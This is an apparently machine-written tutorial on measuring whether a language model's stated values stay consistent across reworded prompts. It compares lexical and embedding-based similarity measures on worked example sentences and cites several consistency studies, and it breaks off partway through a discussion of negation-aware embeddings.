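# Similarity measures for detecting whether a language model's stated values change across prompts

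## What counts as a change in a stated value

Many of the prompts people give language models touch on values, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable, whether the rich pay too much tax, or whether the model itself will be honest. Researchers want to know what positions the replies take, partly because a model with political leanings may influence a society once millions of people use it, as Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Before researchers can attribute a position to a model, they need to know whether it stays the same when the prompt is reworded. They can check this with a similarity measure, which takes two answers and returns a score, or a verdict, on how far they agree.

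A model's answer contains a *stated value* if a reader can take it to declare that the model favours something, opposes it, or will or will not do it. A model can declare the same value under every wording and still choose against it in a concrete case. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes such a mismatch between the values models endorse in the abstract and the choices they make in scenarios. Philosophers make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* lists sincerity as a separate condition on a promise, so the words alone do not show whether the speaker has the intention they express.

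### The evaluation from start to finish

The evaluator rewords a question about values in several ways without changing what it asks. The model answers each version in a new conversation, sometimes more than once, because most models choose words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently. The evaluator then compares the answers in pairs and averages the results into one score.

This way of scoring comes from work on whether models answer factual questions consistently. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave models differently worded sentences with the same blank to fill, such as *Seinfeld* "originally aired on" ___ and *Seinfeld* "premiered on" ___. A consistent model fills both blanks with the same word. With *n* wordings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and the consistency score is the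 share of pairs that match. The best model they tested, BERT-large, scored 61.1%.

Matching words exactly works when an answer is one word long. It fails for sentences, so Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, replaced the exact match with an agreement function *f*:

$$\mathrm{Cons}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

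Here *Y* is the set of answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and *f* returns a number from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). The formula averages *f* over every pair of answers in both orders, so the divisor is *n*(*n* − 1). The order matters only if *f* can give a different result when the answers are swapped, such as when it tests whether one text implies the other. Setting *f* to 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others gives the score of Elazar and colleagues.

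Suppose a model answers four wordings of a question with yes, yes, yes and no. Three of the six pairs agree, so the pairwise score is 0.5. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) instead proposes the share of answers that match the most common one, which here is 0.75. Because the same answers can produce different scores, a reader who does not know which formula was used can easily misjudge the result. Both formulas also need a rule for when two answers match.

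The choice of *f* can matter more than the choice of model. Raj and colleagues scored the same set of GPT-3 answers with several versions of *f*. Counting shared words gave 30.4 out of 100, testing whether the answers implied each other gave 42.5, and a classifier trained to recognise paraphrases gave 62.2. BERTScore, which compares the numerical representations a model assigns to words, gave 92.3. The formula doesn't specify *f*, and almost all disputes about whether a model's stated values have changed are about which *f* to use.

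*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to current models. Its 285 short dilemmas each put a person or animal at little risk next to an object at greater risk. In one, rain falls on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to say which it would move first. One model reworded every dilemma and two others checked the results, which left 262 usable rewordings. Four models then answered each of these four times. The researchers recorded which side each answer put first and compared how often it was the person or animal under the old and the new wording. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share fell from 14.69% to 11.74%. The researchers could not rule out a true difference of zero for any of the four models. For Jev 1.13, however, the plausible range ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of almost 10, so the test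 could have missed a large shift.

Comparing overall rates can also hide changes that comparing answers in pairs reveals. If a model's answer moves from dog to painting in one dilemma and from painting to dog in another, the overall rate stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 13 models answering questions of fact and mathematics. Rewording typically moved average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, yet up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting answers. Opposite changes can cancel out in the same way for questions about values. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, the best current models still frequently change their output when only the phrasing of a prompt changes.

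### The four parts of a commitment

To decide whether two answers agree, an evaluator has to know what in them could differ. The content of a stated value is a *commitment*, and it has four parts:

- **Topic**: what the commitment concerns, such as telling users the truth.
- **Direction**: whether the answer is for or against. Negation reverses it.
- **Strength**: how firmly the answer binds or asserts, as in "must", "should", "may" or "probably".
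- **Conditions**: when the commitment applies, and what exceptions it allows.

In a *reversal*, the direction changes between two answers. In a *weakening*, the direction stays the same, but the value is stated less strongly or with an added exception. In a *faithful rewording*, the words change but all four parts stay the same.

Philosophers of language have long separated strength from the rest of what a speaker does in speaking. Searle and Vanderveken, whose scheme is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count degree of strength as its own component. People use both requesting and insisting to get someone to act, but insisting is stronger. Engineers make the same distinction. For internet standards, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines "must" as an absolute requirement, "should" as a recommendation that allows exceptions for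 valid reasons, and "may" as truly optional.

Ordinary answers don't define their modal words, and a word like "must" can express either obligation, as in Bradner's list, or certainty. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, treat a plain assertion as full commitment to a claim, "must" as partial commitment and "might" as trivial commitment. Someone who says that John must be at home is less sure than someone who says that he is at home. So "must" expresses the strongest obligation but less certainty than a plain statement, and an evaluator can't tell from a list of strong and weak words which meaning an answer is using.

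Some researchers put direction and strength on a single scale. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) quotes a definition from FactBank, a collection of texts labeled for how factual each event is. The definition describes an axis that runs from truly factual to counterfactual through degrees of certainty. This is a reasonable simplification for reports of events, but it works less well for values. It treats a reversal as just a larger change than a weakening, although a model that now opposes honesty calls for a different response from one that has started to hedge about it. A single scale also cannot represent conditions, such as when an answer treats a value as fully binding in nine situations and not at all binding in a tenth.

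### Similar, on the same topic, or equivalent

Two texts share a topic when they concern the same thing, whatever they assert about it. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) gives the example of euthanasia, which a person might oppose morally but not legally. Answers to the moral and legal questions can therefore differ without being inconsistent.

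Similarity is a matter of degree, and the standard scale for it comes from a series of research competitions on semantic textual similarity. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes how human raters use the scale. They give 5 to two sentences that mean the same thing, 4 if only unimportant details differ, and 3 if some important information differs or is missing. A pair that shares only some details gets 2, a pair that shares only a topic gets 1, and a pair with nothing in common gets 0. The scale has no step for contradiction, so raters have to decide how much to lower the score when two sentences differ only by a "not". The paper also distinguishes similarity from relatedness, a looser notion on which opposites can score well. For example, "night" and "day" are highly related but not very similar.

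Two texts are *semantically equivalent* when they commit the speaker to the same thing. Unlike similarity, equivalence has no degrees and is transitive, so if one answer is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first is equivalent to the third. In the series "always", "nearly always", "usually", "often", "sometimes", each word is close in meaning to the next, but the first and last are far apart. Comparing each answer only with the one before it can therefore miss a change that the same similarity threshold would detect between the first and last answers.

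Whether a stated value has changed depends on whether the model's statements of it are equivalent. Most available measures were built to estimate similarity or relatedness, so their scores show whether a value has changed only to the extent that these coincide with equivalence.

### Six sentences to test a measure

Some example answers illustrate the difference. Sentence A is the original answer, and the others are answers the same model might give to a reworded question.

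| | Sentence | What differs from A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I will tell users the truth." | | |
| B | "Everyone who asks me gets an honest answer." | Wording only | Faithful rewording |
| C | "I will not tell users the truth." | Direction | Reversal |
| D | "I will usually tell users the truth." | Strength | Weakening |
| E | "I may tell users the truth." | Strength | Weakening |
| F | "I will tell users the truth unless it upsets them." | Conditions | Weakening |

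B makes the same commitment as A without sharing any of its words, while C keeps every word of A but adds one that reverses the commitment. A good measure should rank B closest to A and C furthest, with D, E and F in between.

Every user in a conversation with a chatbot is asking something, so B leaves nobody out even though its narrower wording covers only people who ask. Whether a rewording is faithful always depends on context, and B might not be a faithful rewording in a setting where the model also volunteers information.

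D and F both allow exceptions. D doesn't specify them, while F specifies one and applies fully in all other cases. Which is worse depends on the user. Someone about to hear bad news can rely on D most of the time but can't rely on F at all. For that user, F is close to a reversal, although it still supports honesty in general.

E is the weakest and most ambiguous of the three. *A Modality Lexicon and its use in Automatic Tagging* (2014) separates words of likelihood from words of permission, and "may" can be either. E can therefore mean that the model will possibly tell the truth or that it is allowed to. Neither reading commits the model to honesty or rejects honesty, so E counts as a weakening rather than a reversal.

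E also shows why the standard of agreement matters. Elazar and colleagues required only that answers not contradict each other, so two different cities given as a person's birthplace would count as a contradiction, but a city and its country would not. By that standard A and E agree, because saying that a model will tell the truth is consistent with saying that it may. A test for contradiction would catch C but miss E, even though E drops nearly all of the commitment in A.

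"Weakening" describes the change from A to D. Rewordings have no natural order, so an evaluator who asked the questions in reverse would record a strengthening instead. The two answers are not equivalent in either order.

### The prompts must be equivalent too

A different answer counts as inconsistency only if the question stayed the same. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the facts in their dilemmas. In one, a cat jumps from a low table towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. In the "Reverse" version, the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone and the cup falls towards a padded box. The wording of the two prompts overlaps heavily, but a model that switches from cup to cat has responded correctly to the new facts. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the endangered person or animal every time in the reversed scenes.

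Accidental changes to a question's meaning are harder to spot. Moore and colleagues started with the question of whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. One rewording asked whether offering such a path is "the government's responsibility". A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, because they can think a policy is wise without thinking that the government owes it to anyone. The researchers removed the rewording.

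Some questions have more than one right answer, so answers to equivalent wordings can differ and still be correct. Elazar and colleagues left out relations such as sharing a border for this reason, since Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria. Similarly, a model told to "Name something you care about" could answer honesty one time and kindness the next without any change in its values.

Evaluators filter their prompts in different ways and discard many of them. Raj and colleagues generated 8,956 rewordings, ranked them with a paraphrase classifier, removed more by hand and kept 3,962. Faghih and colleagues accepted a rewording only if a language model judged that it asked for exactly the same information and a classifier found that each question implied the other. Human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92 to 98% of cases. Even at 98%, two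 rewordings in every hundred may ask something else. If answers rarely change, those rewordings could account for a sizeable share of the changes.

Automatic prompt filters are also a problem because they rely on the same kinds of measure later used to compare the answers. A classifier that misses an added "unless" in a prompt will tend to miss one in a reply. Missing it in a prompt makes a consistent model look inconsistent, while missing it in a reply hides a real inconsistency, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

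Human checking avoids this if the checkers apply a strict enough standard. In *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger had people write the rewordings and an author validate each one, but they allowed small additions that left the correct answer unchanged. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount." A validator could check that the answer still held because the reasoning problems had known solutions. Value questions have no known correct answer to check against, and a detail that looks harmless may be the condition on which the model's position depends, so it is safer to require full equivalence.

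### Multiple-choice and open answers

If the model must pick from fixed options, comparison is trivial, and *f* is the exact match of Elazar and colleagues, which checks whether the two chosen letters are the same. Röttger and colleagues used this format with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts and disagreed when asked for its view. Across ten such minimal rewordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14.

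Forcing a choice is convenient, but it turns refusals and balanced replies into agreement or disagreement. When the researchers presented the options without insisting on a choice, all ten models often declined to pick one. Of 100 replies they read that did not fit the format, 63% presented arguments for both sides and 95% stressed that the model could not hold an opinion. Forcing a choice can also change the answer. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely, and no proposition moved in the other direction. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may be steadier, but the result shows that multiple-choice answers can't be assumed to match what a model would write in its own words.

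Open answers are closer to what users see, but an evaluator can't compare them directly by matching labels. Röttger and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to sort each reply into "agree", "disagree" or "neither". These three labels are enough to catch a reversal such as C, but D and F would both count as agreement with a proposition in favour of honesty, as A does. To detect how D and F differ from A, *f* has to work on the text itself, and in a reply of several paragraphs, A and F may differ only by four words near the end.

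## Measures that compare words

The simplest choices for *f* are *lexical* measures, which compare only the words or characters in the two answers. They need no trained model, take very little computation and always give the same score for the same pair. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) describes earlier consistency scores as averages of BLEU and ROUGE, two lexical measures developed for translation and summarisation.

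### How the measures work

Evaluators usually relax *exact match*, the rule that Elazar and colleagues used, so that "Yes" and "yes" count as the same. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which tests whether models recall facts, compares the first token (a word or part of a word) of the model's output with that of the correct answer. It ignores capitalization and spaces, and counts a match if one token is the beginning of the other. This last rule is reasonable for names and places but risky for opinions, because "no" would match the first word of "not sure".

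*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Evaluators can count the edits in characters or in whole words. A distance of 0 means the texts are identical, and a higher distance means they differ more.

*Token Jaccard* divides the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number of distinct words in either. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two sets of words, then

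$$J = \frac{|W_1 \cap W_2|}{|W_1 \cup W_2|}$$

The result runs from 0 to 1. Sets have no order, so "I value honesty over kindness" and "I value kindness over honesty" score 1 even though they state opposite priorities.

*BLEU* does take some account of order. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it as a way to score a machine translation by its closeness to human ones. It compares *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, usually for *n* from 1 to 4. For each length, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of n-grams in the candidate text that also occur in the reference text. An n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so a candidate can't score well by repeating one matching word. With a single reference, the formula is

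$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

where *c* is the number of words in the candidate and *r* the number in the reference. The first factor lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference, which could otherwise score well by containing only a few safe words.

Papineni and colleagues computed BLEU over a collection of translations and allowed several references for each sentence, so that different word choices could match. An evaluator comparing two answers has only one short text and one reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in that situation BLEU is often close to zero, even for good open-ended outputs. Because BLEU multiplies its precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, two answers that share no run of four words score exactly 0 unless the software adds a correction.

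*ROUGE-L* is one of several measures that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing its length by the *m* words of the reference gives the recall *R*, and dividing it by the *n* words of the candidate gives the precision *P*. The score combines the two:

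$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

*MemPrivacy* (2026) uses the common setting β = 1, which gives recall and precision equal weight and simplifies the formula to 2 × LCS / (*m* + *n*).

### Scores for the six sentences

The table compares each example sentence with the reference, sentence A ("I will tell users the truth."), ignoring capitals and punctuation. The table leaves out exact match because all five sentences score 0 on it.

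| | Sentence | Verdict | Word edits | Token Jaccard | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | "Everyone who asks me gets an honest answer." | Faithful rewording | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | "I will not tell users the truth." | Reversal | 1 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| D | "I will usually tell users the truth." | Weakening | 1 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| E | "I may tell users the truth." | Weakening | 1 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
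| F | "I will tell users the truth unless it upsets them." | Weakening | 4 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

C adds "not" to the six words of A, and D adds "usually", so both have a Jaccard score of 6/7 with A, although C reverses the commitment and D only hedges it. E replaces "will" with "may" and scores 5/7. F keeps all six words, adds four, and scores 6/10. B is the only sentence that makes the same commitment as A, but it gets the lowest score, 0, because the two have no words in common.

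No threshold can fix this ranking. A threshold low enough to accept B as equivalent also accepts the other four, and one high enough to reject C rejects all five. Treating low scores as a sign of equivalence wouldn't help either, since unrelated sentences can also score low. "Paris is the capital of France" shares the word "the" with A and scores 1/11, or 0.09, which is higher than B.

BLEU wrongly puts E closest to A because of where the changed words are. C inserts "not" in the middle of A, which breaks up the runs of words around it, so the four precisions for C are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4. F adds the exception at the end, which leaves every run in A intact. Swapping the two texts can also change the BLEU score, which rises from 0.49 to 0.51 when C is the reference and A is the candidate.

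Counting edits in characters makes the ranking slightly worse. Turning A into C takes four character edits ("not" and a space), while turning A into D takes eight. The reversal (C) is closer to A than the mild hedge (D) is because "not" is shorter than "usually".

### Why negation scores high and rewording scores low

In English, one short word or part of a word, as in "can't" or "immoral", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning may replace nearly every word. Measures that count words therefore tend to score the reversal as the smaller change.

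The longer the answers, the less an added "not" lowers their Jaccard score. If one answer has *n* distinct words and a second answer adds one new word, their score is *n*/(*n* + 1). With 100 distinct words, adding "not" lowers the score only to about 0.99. If the answer already contains "not", adding another leaves the score at 1.

Faithful rewordings that share few words with the original, such as B, are easy to produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers told GPT-4.1 to rewrite model responses, keeping the meaning but as little of the original wording as possible. They read 40 of the rewrites and judged that 39 kept the meaning. The exception came from a question with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country, which left nothing to reword.

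Word overlap can also be low when nobody has tried to reduce it. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer 11,515 Reddit questions in under 50 words each, then compared the answers with summaries of people's replies (*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*). Average ROUGE-L scores ranged from about 7% to 13%, and BLEU scores computed on single words from 0.6% to 7.6%. But a classifier that checks whether one text implies or contradicts another found contradictions in fewer than 7% of pairs.

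The researchers conclude that the models preserved the meaning while paraphrasing heavily. Their results only partly support this, because the classifier labeled 86 to 90% of the pairs neutral, meaning that it found neither implication nor contradiction. Many of the answers may have made a different point. An evaluator can't tell from a ROUGE-L score of 10% whether two answers agree, disagree or make different points.

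### How preparing the text changes the score

Lexical scores also depend on how the software prepares the text. If it leaves punctuation attached to words, "truth." in A and "truth" in F count as different words, and F's Jaccard score drops from 0.60 to 5/11, or 0.45. Some programs also delete *stopwords*, very common words such as "the" and "of". Many stopword lists include "not", and deleting it makes A and C identical, so even exact match scores the reversal as perfect agreement.

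*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE scores and found that only 5% list their settings. In these papers, 76% of citations to ROUGE software were to packages that compute some scores incorrectly. The paper also scored one simple method of summarising news articles under different settings. Deleting stopwords lowered the single-word version of ROUGE by 2.21 points, and stemming, which reduces words such as "telling" to "tell", raised it by 1.68. Both changes are larger than the average difference between the five best models on the same task, which was 0.50 points. Failing to split the text into sentences lowered ROUGE-L by 11.17 points.

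### When only the format changes

Exact match avoids most of these problems if the model answers with a single label, but rewording the prompt can stop it from doing so. Liu and Meng (2026) studied this in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* with 150 questions and instructions covering four types of task. They wrote five variants of each by changing the vocabulary or sentence structure or by expanding the wording, for 900 prompts in total. Five small language models from 2025 answered them at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the choice of words.

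When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, models often answered its variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these replies contained the correct label as a whole word, and the rest contained none of the permitted answers. The type of task predicted this better than the choice of model did.

An exact-match score counts each of these replies as a changed answer. In some of them the model may have given the same answer in other words, in which case the score records a change that did not occur. But the model may also have changed its position in a reply that leaves out the label, so the 78% is not a count of such errors.

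Maiti and Chowdhury measured format and decision separately in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a structured data format. For one rewording of the instructions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category in 94.1% of cases, but both replies contained valid JSON in only 31.1%. Chance variation doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers ran the original prompt three times, the model produced JSON consistently for 98.4% of the items and kept its category for 97.7%. Comparing the full replies as strings would have made nearly stable decisions look very unstable.

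The same confusion can affect scores based on the most common answer. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* reports that, across ten rewordings of school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave its most common answer only 29.6% of the time on average. The paper notes that the model gave its answers in different formats, so part of this apparent instability may come from formatting.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by extracting the label from each reply and comparing the labels. The evaluator needs to count replies without a label separately, because treating them as matches or changes would be a guess.

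### What lexical measures are good for

Exact match works well for short answers from a fixed list. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five rewordings, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For the most consistent model, DeepSeek Reasoner, about 91% of answers matched the majority answer to the same question.

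A high match rate means less if a model gives the same answer to almost everything. A model that says yes at random 90% of the time, and no otherwise, will match itself on 82% of pairs. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If the expected rate is 82%, an observed rate of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. In the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.67 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had a kappa of 0.31, although both had high raw consistency.

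Some of the disagreements may come from rewordings that change the meaning of the question, as with the citizenship question that Moore and colleagues removed. For example, one question is whether higher education "should be provided at no cost to students", and its rewording is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", a phrase that could also cover rent.

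Identical labels can even stand for opposite positions. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, by Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, includes rewordings that replace a word with its antonym. A model that opposes lying should answer no to "Is lying to users acceptable?" and yes to "Is lying to users unacceptable?" Under exact match, these answers count as inconsistent, while answering yes to both counts as consistent even though the answers contradict each other. The evaluator has to convert each label into a position, for or against, before comparing.

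Lexical measures also help find duplicates. The early search engine AltaVista used estimates of Jaccard similarity to remove near-identical web pages. In an evaluation of stated values, the same check shows whether ten supposed rewordings are copies of one prompt, which would make a model look more consistent than it is. Removing duplicate answers can also save work. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* removed repeated answers before asking a model to choose among them. Only exact duplicates are safe to merge without reading, since C is a near-duplicate of A.

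Finally, evaluators can measure word overlap to hold it constant when testing other measures. "I will tell all users the truth" makes essentially the same commitment as A and has a Jaccard score of 6/7 with it, as does C. If another measure rates this sentence as much more similar to A than C is, the number of shared words can't be the reason. Some test collections apply this idea to thousands of pairs.

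*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) proposes a way to correct models' answers to logic problems. To rule out word overlap as an explanation for its results, the paper ran a classifier that uses only which words occur, and kept the problems that this classifier got wrong. With the correction, two Qwen3.5 models still answered 62% and 64% of these problems correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. An evaluator could likewise test a detector of value changes only on pairs of answers that token Jaccard gets wrong.

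## Measures that compare embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model called an *encoder* assigns to a text. Developers train encoders to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, even if the texts share no words. If *f* compares embeddings, it may therefore rate B ("Everyone who asks me gets an honest answer") as close to A ("I will tell users the truth"), although the pair scored 0 on word overlap. C ("I will not tell users the truth") remains a problem, because most encoders give a sentence and its negation very similar vectors.

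### How an encoder turns a sentence into a vector

Many current encoders share a design that Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, described. It has three steps:

1. The software splits the sentence into tokens.
2. A language model such as BERT processes all the tokens together and produces a vector for each. A token's vector depends on the words around it, so "may" gets different vectors in "you may leave now" and "it may rain".
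3. The encoder combines the token vectors into one, usually by averaging them.

The result has the same length for every text, often 768 numbers. To compare two answers with vectors *u* and *v*, the evaluator computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 when vectors point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways, but the formula doesn't ensure that texts with opposite meanings have vectors that point opposite ways.

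Averaging the output vectors of an ordinary language model doesn't work well for comparing sentences. Reimers and Gurevych tested this against people's similarity ratings in seven collections of sentence pairs, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged BERT vectors reached only 0.55, less than the 0.61 of an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Training BERT on about a million sentence pairs labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" raised the correlation to 0.75.

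This training included contradictory sentence pairs, but it didn't require their embeddings to have a low cosine similarity. A classifier predicted each pair's label from the two embeddings, *u* and *v*, and the difference between them at each position. It could therefore recognise a contradiction from differences at a few positions, even if the two vectors were close overall.

Developers train only some models for cosine comparison. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares nineteen models, ten of which had this training. The other nine, including Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models, did not, so an evaluator can't assume that cosines between their vectors reflect similarity.

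Encoding each text separately saves a lot of computation. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with BERT, which had to process every pair together, and about 5 seconds with Sentence-BERT. But a separate encoder produces each text's vector without access to the other text, so it can't compare the two word by word.

Reimers and Gurevych tested Sentence-BERT and BERT on arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Raters counted two arguments as similar only if both the claims and the reasoning matched. When the training data covered all three topics, the larger Sentence-BERT model's correlation with the raters' scores was 0.759, nearly equal to BERT's 0.764. On a topic missing from the training data, its correlation fell to 0.53, compared with 0.60 for BERT. Evaluators of stated values will often ask about topics that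 the encoder's training didn't cover. They also have less need for Sentence-BERT's extra speed, since ten answers to a question make only 45 pairs.

### Matching words one at a time

BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, skips the averaging step and compares token vectors directly. Each token in one text is matched with whichever token in the other has the highest cosine with it. The matching is "greedy", meaning that several tokens can share the same match. If the reference has token vectors *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and the candidate has token vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then

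$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(a_i, b_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \cos(a_i, b_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall (*R*) is the average best match for the reference's tokens, and precision (*P*) is the average best match for the candidate's tokens. People usually report *F*₁, which combines them.

BERTScore handles synonyms that lexical measures miss. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars", which BLEU rates as closer to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "foreign" with "imported" even though the words are spelled differently.

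Negation is harder to detect because, as with token Jaccard, a single unmatched word has little effect on the score, especially in long answers. To use invented numbers, suppose A is the reference and C is the candidate, the six words they share match at 0.95, and the best match for "not" is only 0.60. Recall is 0.95, because every word in A has a good match in C. Precision is (6 × 0.95 + 0.60)/7, or 0.90, and *F*₁ is 0.92.

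An optional setting can make this worse by giving rare words more weight than common ones, on the grounds that rare words reveal more about a text's topic. "Not" is common, so it would usually count for less than the nouns around it.

Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling them with a baseline *b*, the average score for a million pairs of random sentences, so that *R* becomes (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), and likewise for *P* and *F*₁. The 92.3 that Raj and colleagues reported for GPT-3's answers is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it is a raw score of 0.923, it would become 0.85 with a baseline of 0.50, but 0.49 with a baseline of 0.85. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but leaves their order unchanged, so it can't move C below B.

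### Why opposites end up close together

Language models learn about words from their contexts. This relies on the *distributional hypothesis*, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts. For example, people write both "an honest answer" and "a dishonest answer", and the same kinds of action follow "I will" and "I will not". In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason that encoders are insensitive to negation and antonyms.

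Later training can reinforce the effect. Developers commonly train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a title and its article or a question and a passage that answers it. For each text, training raises the cosine with its partner, *s*⁺, relative to the cosines with other texts, *s*⁻, by minimising a loss such as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

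where the temperature τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. The other texts are often drawn at random from the collection, and most of them concern something else. The encoder can therefore achieve a low loss by capturing topic alone. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, points out that "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" would be a nearly ideal pair by this standard, since they share everything except one word.

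Embeddings encode the difference between positive and negative sentences, but it accounts for little of the variation among them. Moghadasi measured how much of the variation among embeddings of review sentences lies along the direction that separates positive from negative ones, and found between 2.4% and 6.7% for four encoders. Cosine similarity adds up contributions from the whole vector, so a component that small barely changes it.

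### Negated sentences score higher than rewordings

In an early test from biomedical research, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of encoder on 1.7 million articles (*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*). Their best single model's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.82 with experts' ratings of 100 sentence pairs. They then made contradictory pairs by negating sentences or swapping in antonyms, and compared these with the pairs that the experts had rated as highly similar.

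| Model | Highly similar pairs | Negated pairs | Antonym pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent2vec | 0.706 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Skip-thoughts | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DM | 0.652 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DBOW | 0.568 | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| fastText CBOW | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| fastText skip-gram | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

All six models gave the contradictory pairs a higher average cosine than the similar ones. The groups contained only 11, 13 and 7 pairs, too few for a significance test. The two fastText models also showed only small differences between negated and similar pairs. Even so, the result shows that a measure can correlate highly with human ratings and still make this error if the rated pairs include few contradictions.

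Encoders have improved a great deal since then, but a larger study, *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), found the same weakness. Cao used sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a program wrote a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. Cao then checked whether the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its partner or to its negation.

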